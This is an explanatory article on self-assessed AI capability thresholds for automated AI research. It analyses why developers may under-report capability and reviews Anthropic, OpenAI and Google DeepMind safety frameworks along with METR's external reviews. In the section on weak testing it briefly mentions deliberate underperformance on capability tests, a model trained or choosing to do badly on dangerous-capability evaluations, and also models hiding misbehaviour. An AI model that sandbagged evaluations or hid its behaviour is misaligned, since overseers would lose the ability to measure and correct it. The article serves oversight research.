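# Self-assessed AI capability thresholds and the incentive to under-report

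## What a self-assessed capability threshold is

A capability threshold is a stated level of ability in an AI system, or of effect on the pace of AI progress, at which a law or the developer's own published policy requires something of the developer. The threshold is self-assessed when the developer judges whether its own system has reached it. Such thresholds exist for several dangers, including help with biological weapons. Those for automated AI research, meaning AI systems that do or greatly speed up the research and engineering behind better AI systems, are unusually hard to apply. Several laws and company policies require safeguards, notifications, outside review or delay when a model is found to have crossed one of these thresholds, and they leave that finding largely to the developer. The worry is that developers will tend to underestimate their systems' capabilities to avoid these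 requirements.

### Automated AI research

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) splits AI research and development into four activities: finding and ranking ideas, designing experiments (which is largely writing and debugging code), running them, and analysing the results. Automation of this work ranges from minimal, where a model suggests hypotheses to a human researcher, to full, where teams of artificial researchers carry out the whole sequence.

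By late 2026 the process was well under way in at least one company. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests what AI systems can do, spent 11 weeks inside Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that the company was progressing on well-defined tasks at roughly twice its earlier pace, and tentatively attributed most of the current acceleration to AI assistance.

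Regulators and developers treat this as a danger sign because the process can reinforce itself. *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) describes how a more capable model supplies more research labour, which adds to total research effort and so produces an even more capable model. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* mentions economic models in which many years of progress at the current rate happen in months. Progress might not keep accelerating this way, because experiments need computing power as well as researchers, and extra labour could be left waiting for chips. Davidson thinks the doubling at Anthropic rules out the strongest versions of that objection, though a shortage of computing power could still slow progress later.

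Even a modest speed-up in AI progress leaves less time for precautions. Suppose a safeguard takes a year to build. If AI progress doubles in speed and work on the safeguard does not, two years' worth of new capability arrives before the safeguard is ready. Chan and colleagues give a reason to expect this gap. Safety is harder to measure than capability, especially if a system hides its misbehaviour, so safety work may be harder to automate. Lawmaking and retraining workers also don't speed up just because AI progress does. Chan and colleagues also take seriously the counterargument that automated researchers could build better defences and better tools for checking AI work, and that the logs they leave make their work easier to audit than a human's.

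### How an if-then rule works

Most rules about dangerous capabilities are conditional. In *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction*, Karnofsky (2024) describes a promise that if a model has capability X, protections Y must be in place, and the developer will delay release or further development until they are. Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea in 2023, discloses that he is married to Anthropic's president. The conditional form is appealing because people who disagree about how soon a danger will arrive can still agree on what to do if it does.

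A working rule of this kind has four parts: a threshold, some evidence, a determination and a consequence. In Karnofsky's example, the threshold is a model's ability to coach a malicious novice to a substantial chance of making and releasing a catastrophic chemical or biological weapon. The consequence is that the developer may offer the model only in settings where a determined user would reliably fail to extract that coaching, and must protect the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained system) from theft by terrorists. A developer who can do neither should not release the model or even store it.

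Nobody can run the decisive experiment, in which novices try to build a real weapon with the model's help, so developers use easier tests, such as biology exam questions. A model that fails an easy test would presumably fail the real task too. This gives the developer a rule-out, which is an argument that the model is safely below the threshold. Passing is much weaker evidence that the model can do the real task, because it may have memorised similar questions or be unable to do anything harder. Failure can also mislead, since the model may do far better with different prompts, more tools or further training. Karnofsky concludes that developers will probably never be able to rule out a capability completely, and suggests a buffer, so that the consequence begins when tests show that the model is near the threshold.

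A determination is the developer's formal finding that a model has or has not crossed the threshold, and it links the evidence to the consequence. Once a model passes the easy tests, the developer can no longer use them to rule out that the model has crossed, but passing does not automatically lead to a finding that it has. The developer can keep looking for evidence or make a precautionary designation, which means treating the model as over the threshold because the developer cannot show that it is under.

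### Three powers inside "self-assessment"

The term "self-assessment" often conflates three powers: writing the threshold, measuring a model against it, and deciding whether the model has reached it. A rule can give a developer any of these powers without the others.

In an invented example, a rule requires developers such as the company Larkfield to wait 90 days before releasing a model if AI has doubled the pace of their research. The rule could divide the work in at least three ways.

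| Version of the rule | Who writes the threshold | Who measures | Who makes the determination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside testing | Legislature | Government laboratory | Larkfield |
| In-house testing | Legislature | Larkfield | Larkfield |
| Own policy | Larkfield | Larkfield | Larkfield |

Suppose a fair reading of all the evidence puts the speed-up between 1.7 and 2.3 times. Under outside testing, Larkfield receives that range from the laboratory and must interpret it. It can emphasize the lower half, but anyone with the laboratory's report can see that it has done so. In-house testing gives Larkfield much more influence over the result, because it picks the tasks, the staff who answer the survey and the baseline year, and the range may come out as 1.4 to 1.9. If a rule only requires Larkfield to have a policy, the company could have set the threshold at a threefold speed-up from the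 start, or could raise it to that level next spring.

Real arrangements mix these versions and add smaller powers, such as deciding what the public may read. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund's commentary on the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, points out that Anthropic sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact. A company also keeps the power of determination when outsiders measure its models. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its mid-July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. METR could publish that opinion, but it was still up to Anthropic to determine whether the threshold had been crossed.

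### Countable and judged thresholds

How much discretion a developer has in assessing its own model depends on what the threshold refers to. Some thresholds refer to a countable quantity, usually training compute, which is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The EU AI Act, for instance, presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations has high-impact capabilities. An engineer can calculate the figure from the number of chips, their speed and the hours they ran, and a second engineer with the same records should get a similar result.

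A compute count is only a loose proxy for a model's capability. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) describes overall capability as the product of training compute and algorithmic efficiency. A developer with better algorithms therefore gets a more capable model from the same amount of compute, and automated research would improve those algorithms.

Other thresholds specify the effect itself. Anthropic's policy, for example, depends on whether AI has roughly doubled the pace of progress. This is closer to what people fear, but it requires judging how long the same company would have taken to do the same research without AI.

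METR has tried to observe that world on a small scale. In early 2025 it paid experienced open-source programmers to work on tasks they chose themselves, and randomly decided which tasks they could do with AI. The tasks with AI took 19% longer, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. METR repeated the experiment from August 2025 with newer tools and 57 programmers. In a February update, METR (2026) reported that more programmers refused to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI, and that 30% to 50% of participants held back some tasks for the same reason. One avoided submitting tasks that would take him two hours with AI and twenty without it. Lower pay, $50 an hour instead of $150, probably also kept some programmers away. Programmers who returned from the first study now worked about 18% faster with AI, and new recruits 4% faster, but both confidence intervals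 included zero. METR thinks the true effect is probably larger, because the people and tasks that gain most from AI were missing from the study.

A whole company cannot serve as its own control group. The nearest substitute is its past, when its staff, chips and methods were also different. METR's estimate of a doubling at Anthropic relies on this kind of comparison. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR handled the benchmarks, and was 1.4 times once METR included other companies' models. If the threshold is two, that range includes values both above and below it.

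Benchmarks, the standard sets of test tasks, can no longer separate a slightly better model from a much better one when every new model scores near full marks. Chan and colleagues cite Claude Opus 4.6, an early 2026 model that had saturated all of Anthropic's tests of hacking skill. Longer and harder tasks help for a while. METR rates tasks by how long they take a human, and its November 2026 update added some far longer than any in its original set. Even so, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure.

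The tests also favour tasks that computers can mark automatically, such as code and mathematics, where models have improved fastest. Choosing a promising research direction can't be marked this way, so METR added tasks that need judgement. Models did badly on these. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. A developer could honestly cite the coding scores as evidence that automation is close, or the judgement scores as evidence that it is far off.

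The remaining option is to survey staff. Surveys are cheap, and developers rely on them, but METR (2026) reviewed an Anthropic risk report in May and judged that the company's survey gave little evidence about the level of risk, because the sample was small, the framing and answer options were poor, and METR's earlier work had shown how hard it is to get calibrated answers to such questions. Chan and colleagues expect researchers to overestimate AI's help while it is new and underestimate it once they take it for granted. It can also be unclear what the estimates measure. Another METR (2026) survey asked about speed and value separately, because people use AI for extra tasks that it does quickly but that they wouldn't otherwise have bothered with.

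Even a perfectly calibrated answer from staff would measure the wrong quantity, because speeding up their work is not the same as speeding up AI progress overall. Anthropic employees informally report that AI speeds up their work about 12 times, while METR estimates that it speeds up overall progress about two times. Cotra shows that both figures can be right. Progress comes from training compute and from better algorithms. If algorithms used to supply half of it and compute keeps growing as before, algorithms must improve three times as fast for total progress to double. If they supplied two-thirds, they must improve 2.5 times as fast. Allowing for uncertainty, she uses a range of two to three. Finding better algorithms takes both labour and computing power for experiments. In a simple model that weights the two equally, the rate of discovery rises with the square root of labour, so effective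 labour has to grow four to nine times. Since easy discoveries run out sooner when research goes faster, she raises this to about ten, a figure she calls very uncertain. A threshold that says AI has "doubled research speed" without naming the quantity could therefore be long past by one measure and barely reached by another.

### What a positive determination costs

The most common consequence of crossing a threshold is a duty to add safeguards, which mainly takes money and skilled people. Painter's *Challenges in Creating "If-Then Commitments" for Extreme Security* describes security requirements as a standard use for capability thresholds. These requirements become much more demanding as the potential thief becomes more capable. Protecting a model's weights from criminals is a large project, and protecting them from a hostile state is harder still. Williams and Freund relay Karnofsky's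 view that nobody can currently meet the highest published standard.

Duties to notify a regulator or publish a report take little work to carry out, but they threaten secrecy, because the best evidence that AI is speeding up research also reveals to competitors how the research works. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it aimed to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers". External review, in which an outside body examines non-public evidence and publishes its assessment, also takes staff time (METR interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees) and carries the risk that the reviewer will disagree in public.

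Delay hurts a developer far more. A developer that holds back a model loses the revenue from it, and if the rule also stops further training, the developer falls behind every rival that continues. Karnofsky concedes that patchy enforcement could put responsible developers at this disadvantage. A halt with no end date is the extreme case because the developer cannot budget for it.

Publicity can accompany any of these, even if the rule doesn't provide for it. On the day METR released its assessment, AP (2026) reported the finding under a headline that mentioned calls for a slowdown. Four days later, Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, praised Anthropic for letting the investigators in and urged Congress to subpoena the company for the rest.

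## Why a costly threshold may reward a low estimate

A developer that finds its model over a threshold brings these costs on itself, and one that finds it under avoids them. The argument that self-assessment therefore leads to low estimates rests on five premises:

1. Crossing the threshold is costly to the developer.
2. The developer makes the determination.
3. Near the threshold, the evidence allows more than one answer.
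4. Outsiders rarely catch or punish an answer that is too low.
5. No equally strong motive pushes the developer towards a high answer.

If all five conditions hold, developers with models near a threshold will report "below" more often than their evidence warrants. This is a tendency, so a few developers who report candidly against their own interest would not disprove it.

### If a premise fails

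A developer has a reason to under-report its capabilities when crossing a threshold requires safeguards that are expensive and mostly benefit other people. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review of the field, describes this as a market failure: when harms fall on third parties, arrive late or are hard to trace, companies have less reason to pay to prevent them. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) adds a reason that comes from the report itself. In Ding's mathematical model, a laboratory with proof of a dangerous capability can warn the people who would defend against it, but a rival may take the warning as a sign of progress and bring forward its own next investment. This pursuit hurts advanced laboratories more, so they withhold warnings more often. Many threshold rules, unlike Ding's model, require an answer, but a developer that would rather stay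 silent can still report that it is below the threshold.

If someone other than the developer decided whether a model had crossed the threshold, this argument would be weaker but would still apply. The developer would still want a low estimate, and it could choose which results to share or lobby over where the threshold is set.

Clear evidence would make under-reporting harder, because a developer could then report a low estimate only by lying outright, and everyone who had seen the figures would have to keep quiet. A count of training compute is nearly that clear, but the evidence about Claude Opus 4.6 was much less clear. According to *When the evaluator becomes the evaluated*, a post on the forum LessWrong, one experimental setup produced a 427-fold speed-up on a test task with a threshold of 100-fold. Anthropic then based its finding about the model's autonomy mainly on a survey of 16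 employees and on general impressions, and said it was in a "gray zone" where it could no longer simply rule the capability out. With 16 respondents, one changed answer shifts the survey result by about six percentage points.

The argument would also fail if outsiders reliably caught low estimates and penalized companies for them. But most of the evidence about automated AI research is inside the company. Even after its 11 weeks at Anthropic, METR reported that much of the redacted evidence had "multiple plausible interpretations" and that researchers on both sides were very unsure what it showed overall. A reviewer in that position can disagree with a determination but will struggle to show that it was dishonest.

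A developer might also gain from a high estimate, since investors may like to hear that a company's AI speeds up its research. If that motive were as strong as the incentive to under-report, the two could cancel out, and if it were stronger, the estimate would be biased upwards.

### A simple model of the choice

The premises about cost, detection and punishment fit into one inequality. A developer gains from a low report when

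C > p × F + R

where C is the cost of crossing, p is the chance that someone shows the report to be too low, F is the penalty if they do, and R is the expected loss of reputation.

Apart from R, this comes from the economics of law enforcement. Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, asked when people will admit to a harmful act, such as a polluting spill. In their model, an authority examines some of those who don't. Someone who did harm will admit it only if the sanction for admitting it is no larger than the chance of being examined times the sanction for being found out.

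Larkfield, the invented company, must wait 90 days before releasing a model if AI has doubled the pace of its research. Suppose its staff privately think that the best single estimate is 2.1 times, and that the wait would cost $300 million in lost revenue. A regulator examines half of all "below" reports but, because the evidence is unclear, recognises only one in five of the understatements it examines, so the chance of detection is 10%. The fine is $500 million, which makes the expected fine $50 million. Customers and employees may also distrust a conveniently low report even if nobody has disproved it, at an expected cost of $40 million. A low report therefore saves $300 million and has an expected cost of $90 million. Each later row of the table changes one term, with amounts in millions of dollars.

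| Case | Cost of crossing | Chance of detection | Penalty | Expected reputational loss | Gain from a low report |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 300 | 10% | 500 | 40 | +210 |
| Crossing only requires a notification | 60 | 10% | 500 | 40 | −30 |
| The regulator catches more low reports | 300 | 60% | 500 | 40 | −40 |
| The fine is six times larger | 300 | 10% | 3,000 | 40 | −40 |
| Customers and staff care more | 300 | 10% | 500 | 260 | −10 |
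| Crossing requires a year-long halt | 2,000 | 10% | 500 | 40 | +1,910 |

With the original fine, the regulator would have to catch more than 52% of low reports before honest reporting cost the company less. A larger fine would lower that percentage, and in Kaplow and Shavell's basic model the largest feasible penalty is best because it reduces the number of examinations needed. But examiners also make mistakes about honest people. If Larkfield sincerely believed the figure was 1.9, but faced a $3 billion fine if a reviewer preferred 2.1, it might declare a crossing just to be safe. Kaplow and Shavell find that self-reporting remains worthwhile when examiners err, but they accept that errors can justify a lower penalty if people dislike risk.

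The chance of detection also depends on how far the model exceeds the threshold. Few outsiders could prove that a speed-up was 2.1 times rather than 1.9. If the speed-up were four times, the pace of new models would be hard to hide, and the chance of detection might be 90%. The expected cost of a low report would then be $490 million, compared with the $300 million saved. The incentive to under-report is therefore strongest just over the threshold, where honest people are also most likely to disagree about whether the model has crossed it.

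The inequality leaves out several factors that matter in practice. A low report saves a developer less if it must still serve the 90 days when caught. Some executives may want the safeguards because they believe the danger is real, and some employees will refuse to sign a figure they think is wrong.

### Why a sharp line matters

Larkfield pays nothing at a speed-up just under two and $300 million at two. Economists call this a notch, a point where a small change in a reported quantity causes a jump in cost. Kleven and Waseem (2012), in *Behavioral Responses to Notches*, studied notches using the records of everyone who filed a personal income tax return in Pakistan from 2006 to 2008. Each tax bracket had its own rate, which applied to a person's entire income.

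Under a hypothetical tax of 5% on incomes up to 100,000 rupees and 7.5% on the whole of any higher income, someone who earns 100,000 keeps 95,000, while someone who earns 101,000 keeps only 93,425. A person must earn more than about 102,700 to keep more than 95,000. Nobody who understood the schedule and could freely adjust their income would choose to earn between 100,000 and 102,700.

Kleven and Waseem found more taxpayers than expected just below the cutoffs and fewer than expected just above them. The pattern was stronger among the self-employed, who have more opportunity to evade tax and can change their working hours more easily. In 2008 a reform let wage earners choose a schedule that replaced the notches with kinks, where a higher rate applies only to income above the cutoff. The bunching at the old notches disappeared, and there was no statistically significant bunching at the new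 kinks.

Larkfield's rule could also remove the notch. Suppose the waiting period started at a speed-up of 1.5 and grew by nine days for each additional 0.1, reaching 90 days at 2.5. Reporting 1.9 instead of 2.1 would then save 18 days, worth $60 million, which is less than the expected $90 million cost of a low report. Under the original rule, the same shift saves the full $300 million.

A gradual rule spreads a small temptation to under-report over a wide range of reports. It is also hard to apply to safeguards that don't come in small units. A company can wait 18 days, but a fifth of a security system won't stop a hostile state. In a plan for a government-led project, *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) suggests another way to soften the jump, which is to make developers report when capabilities cross a level well below the one that triggers a pause. Reporting that crossing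 would have little consequence for the developer, and the overseer would already know about the model when the decision about a pause came.

Many people do not respond even to a strong incentive. About 90% of the Pakistani wage earners in the range where they would have been better off earning less stayed there, as did 50% to 80% of the self-employed. Kleven and Waseem attribute much of this to inattention and a poor understanding of the tax system. Neither is likely at an AI company with its own lawyers, so the comparison may understate how strongly developers would respond. However, a self-employed person can under-report income alone, while a capability determination involves many people.

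### Why harsher consequences can make reports less candid

If a legislature requires a year-long halt when the threshold is crossed and changes nothing else, the gain from a low report rises about ninefold, as the last row of Larkfield's table shows. Kaplow and Shavell's model gives the amount of checking needed to offset this. To keep everyone truthful, the authority must examine those who report no harm with a probability at least equal to the highest cost of admitting harm divided by the maximum penalty.

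For Larkfield's 90-day wait, leaving reputation aside, the required chance of examination is 300 divided by 500, or 60%. This assumes that an examination always finds the truth, and the figure would be higher if the evidence were unclear. For the halt it is 2,000 divided by 500, or 400%, so no amount of checking would make honesty cheaper unless the penalty rose too, and a company can't pay more than it has. The model also implies that examiners should concentrate on the people who report the least. For AI, reviewers would spend most of their time on "below" reports and little on developers that declare a crossing.

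Kaplow and Shavell recommend a discount for people who report their own ordinary offences, and they think most existing discounts are too small. A discount does no harm in these cases because the sanction is a payment. A polluter who is certain to pay $50,000 for a spill has as much reason to prevent it as one with a 10% chance of paying $500,000.

An AI threshold is different because much of the cost of crossing it comes from the protection itself. Cutting Larkfield's wait from 90 days to 15 would lower its cost to $50 million and make an honest report worthwhile, but it would also give up most of the time the rule was meant to provide. A legislature can safely reduce only the costs that protect nobody, such as the exposure of trade secrets. Ding's model offers some support for this, because a narrow confidential channel alongside public warnings can sharply reduce the chance that each warning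 prompts a rival to accelerate. Paying laboratories to report can be less helpful, because it produces more warnings but also makes each one more likely to provoke acceleration.

Harsher consequences may still make people safer, because a developer that wants to avoid a halt could slow its research and actually stay below the threshold. Whether the rule works then depends on how much easier it is to lower the estimate than to slow the research. For a threshold that developers assess by judgment, such as the pace of progress, lowering the estimate is probably much easier.

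### Five ways to end up below the line

The crudest method is to report a false number. Larkfield's analysts conclude that the speed-up is 2.1, but the company tells the regulator that it is 1.6. This takes deliberate dishonesty and leaves behind documents and witnesses.

A company can read mixed evidence favourably without stating a false figure, by reporting only the lower half of a range or leaving out a doubt. In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had sped up its work considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), METR found that the private version of the report gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought that figure was more likely too high than too low, but the report added that a speed-up above two was plausible. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the company's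 indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. The public wording matched the central estimate but did not show how close it was to the threshold.

A developer that tests weakly never produces the inconvenient evidence. Larkfield could give its testers two days and basic tools when a month and better tools would have revealed much more. *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (2024) explains that outsiders would find this hard to spot because there is no fixed standard for how much testing is enough. The methods for drawing out a model's full ability change quickly, and stronger results often take more money and time. A developer could go further and train a model to do badly on tests of dangerous capabilities, though evaluators can check for this. In its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5, described in its *Progress Report* (2025), METR asked OpenAI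 to answer an assurance checklist and used AI to review the model's written reasoning. METR concluded that the model was probably not underperforming on purpose, but expected that extending the approach to more capable models would take much more work.

A company can delay deciding whether it has crossed a threshold. Larkfield's first survey suggests a doubling, so it orders a second one and releases the model while it waits for the results. Outsiders would find this hard to distinguish from caution. In early November 2026, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatic acceleration. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in its investigation, read METR's public findings and judged that Anthropic had already crossed it. Her disagreement shows that the timing was open to dispute, but it isn't evidence that Anthropic was stalling.

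A developer can raise the threshold instead of lowering its estimate, as Larkfield would if it measured 2.1 and raised its trigger to three. Real revisions are rarely so blatant, and some improve a vague rule. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists an updated threshold for automated AI research among the policy changes since the previous report. Mowshowitz observes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the company's definitions had become more detailed. He expects laboratories to modify a threshold if a model crosses it harmlessly, but also to treat a plainly dangerous model as if it had crossed. Common thresholds would prevent developers from rewriting their own. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) proposes a set of them, including one for automated AI research based on the rate of AI progress. Developers could still interpret the evidence in their own favour, run weak tests or delay.

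A law that punished only false statements would catch Larkfield's hiding of the 2.1 figure but not the other four methods. Those methods can also be used innocently, because testers sometimes run out of time and vague rules need clearer wording.

### Telling bias from honest error

Suppose Larkfield's true speed-up is 2.1 and honest estimates scatter around it with a standard deviation of 0.3. An honest developer would get a figure below two about 37% of the time, and a biased developer that subtracts 0.3 from every estimate would get one about 75% of the time. If an outsider who thought the two kinds of developer equally likely saw a report of "below" and later learned the true speed-up, the odds of bias would rise from even to only about two to one. Outsiders seldom learn the true speed-up, so a single report near the threshold is even weaker evidence of bias.

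A badly argued report is also only weak evidence that its conclusion is wrong. In its May 2026 review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR found that the company had counted a missing survey response as a negative one and had overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research a great deal before fully automating it. On the report's evidence alone, METR would probably have rejected the conclusion that the risk was very low. It accepted the conclusion because other evidence, including METR's own tests, had since shown that the model could not do research and development in key fields.

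Repeated errors in the same direction are stronger evidence of bias than a single error. If an honest developer's mistakes are equally likely to be too high or too low, the chance that five independent mistakes are all too low is one in 32. The same reasoning applies to choices within a single assessment, such as which baseline year to use or how to treat missing answers. If ten such choices all lowered the estimate, the pattern would be hard to attribute to chance.

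In practice, errors are seldom independent. A developer that uses the same flawed survey five times will repeat its error each time. Estimates based on past data also tend to be too low when progress is speeding up. Mowshowitz notes that the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, the document Anthropic published about that model, put the speed-up at 1.5 times or more. The card for a Haiku model gave about 1.7, and adding newer unreleased models raised the estimate to about 1.9. The estimates could have risen because a cautious company was bringing them into line with evidence it already had, or because research really was getting faster.

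People with no threshold to avoid also guessed too low. According to Mowshowitz, METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, and the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. A fair test of bias would therefore compare a developer's errors with those of people who had no stake in the result and saw the same evidence. The developer's incentives would explain little if both groups guessed equally low, but would be a much better explanation if the developer consistently guessed lower.

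Another test is whether estimates cluster just below the threshold. Without a notch, estimates from many developers should spread fairly smoothly on either side of two. Many reports at 1.8 and 1.9 with hardly any at 2.1 would suggest that the threshold was affecting the answers. The evidence would be stronger if the cluster moved with the threshold, just as the bunching in Pakistan disappeared when the notch did.

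Clustering alone would not show that the reports were false. Kleven and Waseem compared taxpayers' own declarations with the wages reported by third parties, and estimated that about two-thirds of the wage earners' response was a real change in earnings. AI developers might likewise hold back their research to stay under a threshold. The test also needs far more cases than exist today, since a single figure close to two, such as METR's 1.97, can't form a cluster. Kleven and Waseem had a whole country's tax returns, while only a few companies build the most capable AI models, and they don't all use the same threshold.

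## AI research thresholds in company safety frameworks

How much a developer gains from a low estimate of its model's capabilities depends on what it would have to do if the model crossed a threshold. The companies that build the most capable models have largely set these requirements themselves in safety frameworks, which are published policies that tie safeguards to capabilities. Anthropic issued the first in September 2023, and Williams and Freund count 11 other companies that have followed.

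Three of these documents set thresholds for automated AI research: version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect in July; version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025); and version 3 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (September 2025). The security levels in the table come from the research organisation RAND, which grades protection of model weights from 1 to 5. Level 4 would protect the weights against theft by states.

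| Threshold | Test | Who decides | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, automated R&D | Models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at up to five times the cost, or AI progress has doubled in pace, plausibly because of automation | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Work on security, logging and alignment tests; outside review if Anthropic redacts its public report heavily; delay in two competitive scenarios |
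| OpenAI, High | The model helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 | Company leadership, advised by an internal safety group | Security controls at OpenAI's High standard |
| OpenAI, Critical | A superhuman research-scientist agent, or a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months | Company leadership, advised by an internal safety group | A halt to development until OpenAI has specified safeguards that meet its Critical standard |
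| Google DeepMind, acceleration level 1 | Use of the model has sped up AI progress substantially compared with historical rates | Google's internal governance bodies | Security at about RAND level 3 |
| Google DeepMind, automation level 1 | The model could do all the work of any Google team that improves AI, at comparable cost | Google's internal governance bodies | Security at about RAND level 4 |

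In every row, the company that built the model also makes the determination.

### Two ways to cross Anthropic's threshold

Anthropic's threshold covers any field, such as energy, robotics or weapons, in which fast progress could threaten international security. For now the company evaluates only AI research, because it is easier to assess and because faster progress there could quickly lead to the other dangers.

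One way to cross the threshold is full substitution, which means Anthropic's models could do the work of its entire research staff at no more than five times the cost. If a company spent $1 billion a year on researchers and engineers, models would have to be able to replace them all for $5 billion a year or less. A system that did everything except choose research directions wouldn't qualify, however little it cost. This is a demanding test, and a company that still needs some of its researchers has a good argument that its models haven't met it.

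The other way is "dramatic acceleration". This applies if Anthropic observes that AI capabilities are improving at twice the normal rate, or expects them to, and automation plausibly accounts for much of the doubling, rather than extra staff or computing power. The trend must also look likely to lead to even faster progress.

The policy illustrates the doubling with a year in which training compute triples and algorithms become three times as efficient. Together these produce a 9-fold gain, so the new model is about as good as one built by the old methods with nine times the compute. Doubling the pace means fitting two such years into one. Because the gains multiply, the total is 9 × 9, or 81-fold. An 18-fold gain in one year would be only about 1.3 times the normal pace.

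If compute still only triples, algorithms have to supply the remaining factor of 27, which is three ordinary years of algorithmic progress in one year. That matches the threefold improvement Cotra calculated for a developer that gets half its progress from algorithms.

To tell a pace of 1.9 times from the threshold of 2, Anthropic would have to know its annual gain to within about 20%, since 1.9 gives a 65-fold gain on the same baseline. The range that Lorica reported for METR's estimate, 1.1 to 2.9 times, corresponds to gains from 11-fold to about 585-fold.

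Some of the policy's wording makes the threshold easier to cross. Automation only has to be a plausible cause, and an expected doubling counts as much as an observed one. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic declared the threshold met in November 2026 because of expected future models rather than current ones.

Anthropic's threshold requires progress to be twice as fast as the company would expect without significant help from AI, and also twice the fastest pace it has seen without such help over at least three generations of models. AI that only made up for a slowdown elsewhere would therefore not count, as Anthropic made clear when it reworded the threshold in July. Anthropic itself estimates what the pace would be without AI.

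### What a crossing costs Anthropic

Anthropic's own experts draft the risk report, and colleagues look for weaknesses in it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, then make the final decision on whether the assessment is adequate and what to do next. They inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose the board, only after approving the report. The same two people propose changes to the policy, which the board approves after consulting the trust. The officer also settles questions about how to interpret the policy.

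A few of Anthropic's rules make it harder to hide an unwelcome finding. At least 200 employees receive the report without redactions. Staff can report suspected violations anonymously, and Anthropic promises not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop them from raising safety concerns in public. In the simple model of a developer's choice, these measures raise the chance that someone will expose a report that understates a model's capabilities.

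After a model crosses the threshold, Anthropic plans to complete ambitious security research projects, log all its critical AI development and use AI to search the logs for threats. It also plans to test its models' alignment systematically and have an internal team that finds more ways around its safeguards than outside bounty hunters do. These are public goals rather than firm commitments, and Anthropic had started on several of them before it declared a crossing. Anthropic (2026) announced in April that it had launched the security projects. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), it met its goal for finding ways around safeguards on October 6, almost three months early. Declaring a crossing burdens a company only with work it would not have done anyway, so these goals add little to the incentive to understate capabilities.

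Outside review is mandatory only when a report covers a model over the threshold and Anthropic has redacted so much that a reader of the public version could not judge its conclusions. The chief executive, the Responsible Scaling Officer, the board or the trust can decide that the redactions are that heavy. The trust must approve the reviewer, and the reviewing organisation must have no financial interest in Anthropic. Reviewers see almost everything and comment publicly on the reasoning, the conclusions and the redactions. Anthropic asks for these comments within 30 days but can release a model without waiting for them.

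This could embarrass the company, but it isn't wholly new. The trust can request a review at any time, and METR had published reviews of two Anthropic risk reports before the company declared a threshold crossed.

Delay would be a far greater burden, and Anthropic commits to it in only two situations. The first is when Anthropic has a model over the threshold, or will have one very soon, and there is clear evidence that no competitor is close. Anthropic would then delay development and release as needed until it could make a strong argument that it had contained the catastrophic risk, or until it no longer believed it had a significant lead. The second is when there is strong evidence that every competitor that has such a model, or is about to have one, can make the same argument. Anthropic would then delay until its own precautions were at least as good as theirs.

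Neither commitment applies if a careless rival is close behind, the situation Anthropic most wants to prepare for. Anthropic says it would still "strongly consider" a pause, but it would make that decision itself.

Both commitments also depend on what Anthropic knows about its competitors. Companies keep their unreleased models secret, so the evidence will often be unclear, and Anthropic has not committed to delay in those cases. A company that wanted to avoid a delay could overstate how close its rivals were instead of understating its own model's capabilities.

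### Why Anthropic dropped its pause commitment

Until February 2026, crossing a threshold could in principle have stopped Anthropic from deploying or even storing a model. Version 2.2 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* allowed the company to do either only if the model was far enough below the thresholds or the required safeguards were in place. Williams and Freund describe the earlier policy as a commitment to pause if the safeguards weren't ready in time.

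That policy had two thresholds for AI research. A model reached the lower one when it could do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher, and Anthropic then had to make an affirmative case that it had reduced the risks to an acceptable level. The upper one was the ability to dramatically accelerate AI research. The February rewrite, version 3.0, kept only an updated upper threshold and made the affirmative case a recommendation for the whole industry.

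On February 10, Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the lower threshold, but said that it was getting harder to rule this out with confidence. Two weeks later, Anthropic removed the threshold. The timing raises the suspicion that it wanted to avoid the consequences of reaching it, but a developer might also remove a threshold because it had found its own test unworkable. Anthropic had also published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6 without waiting for a model to cross the threshold, so the public mainly lost the guarantee of such analysis.

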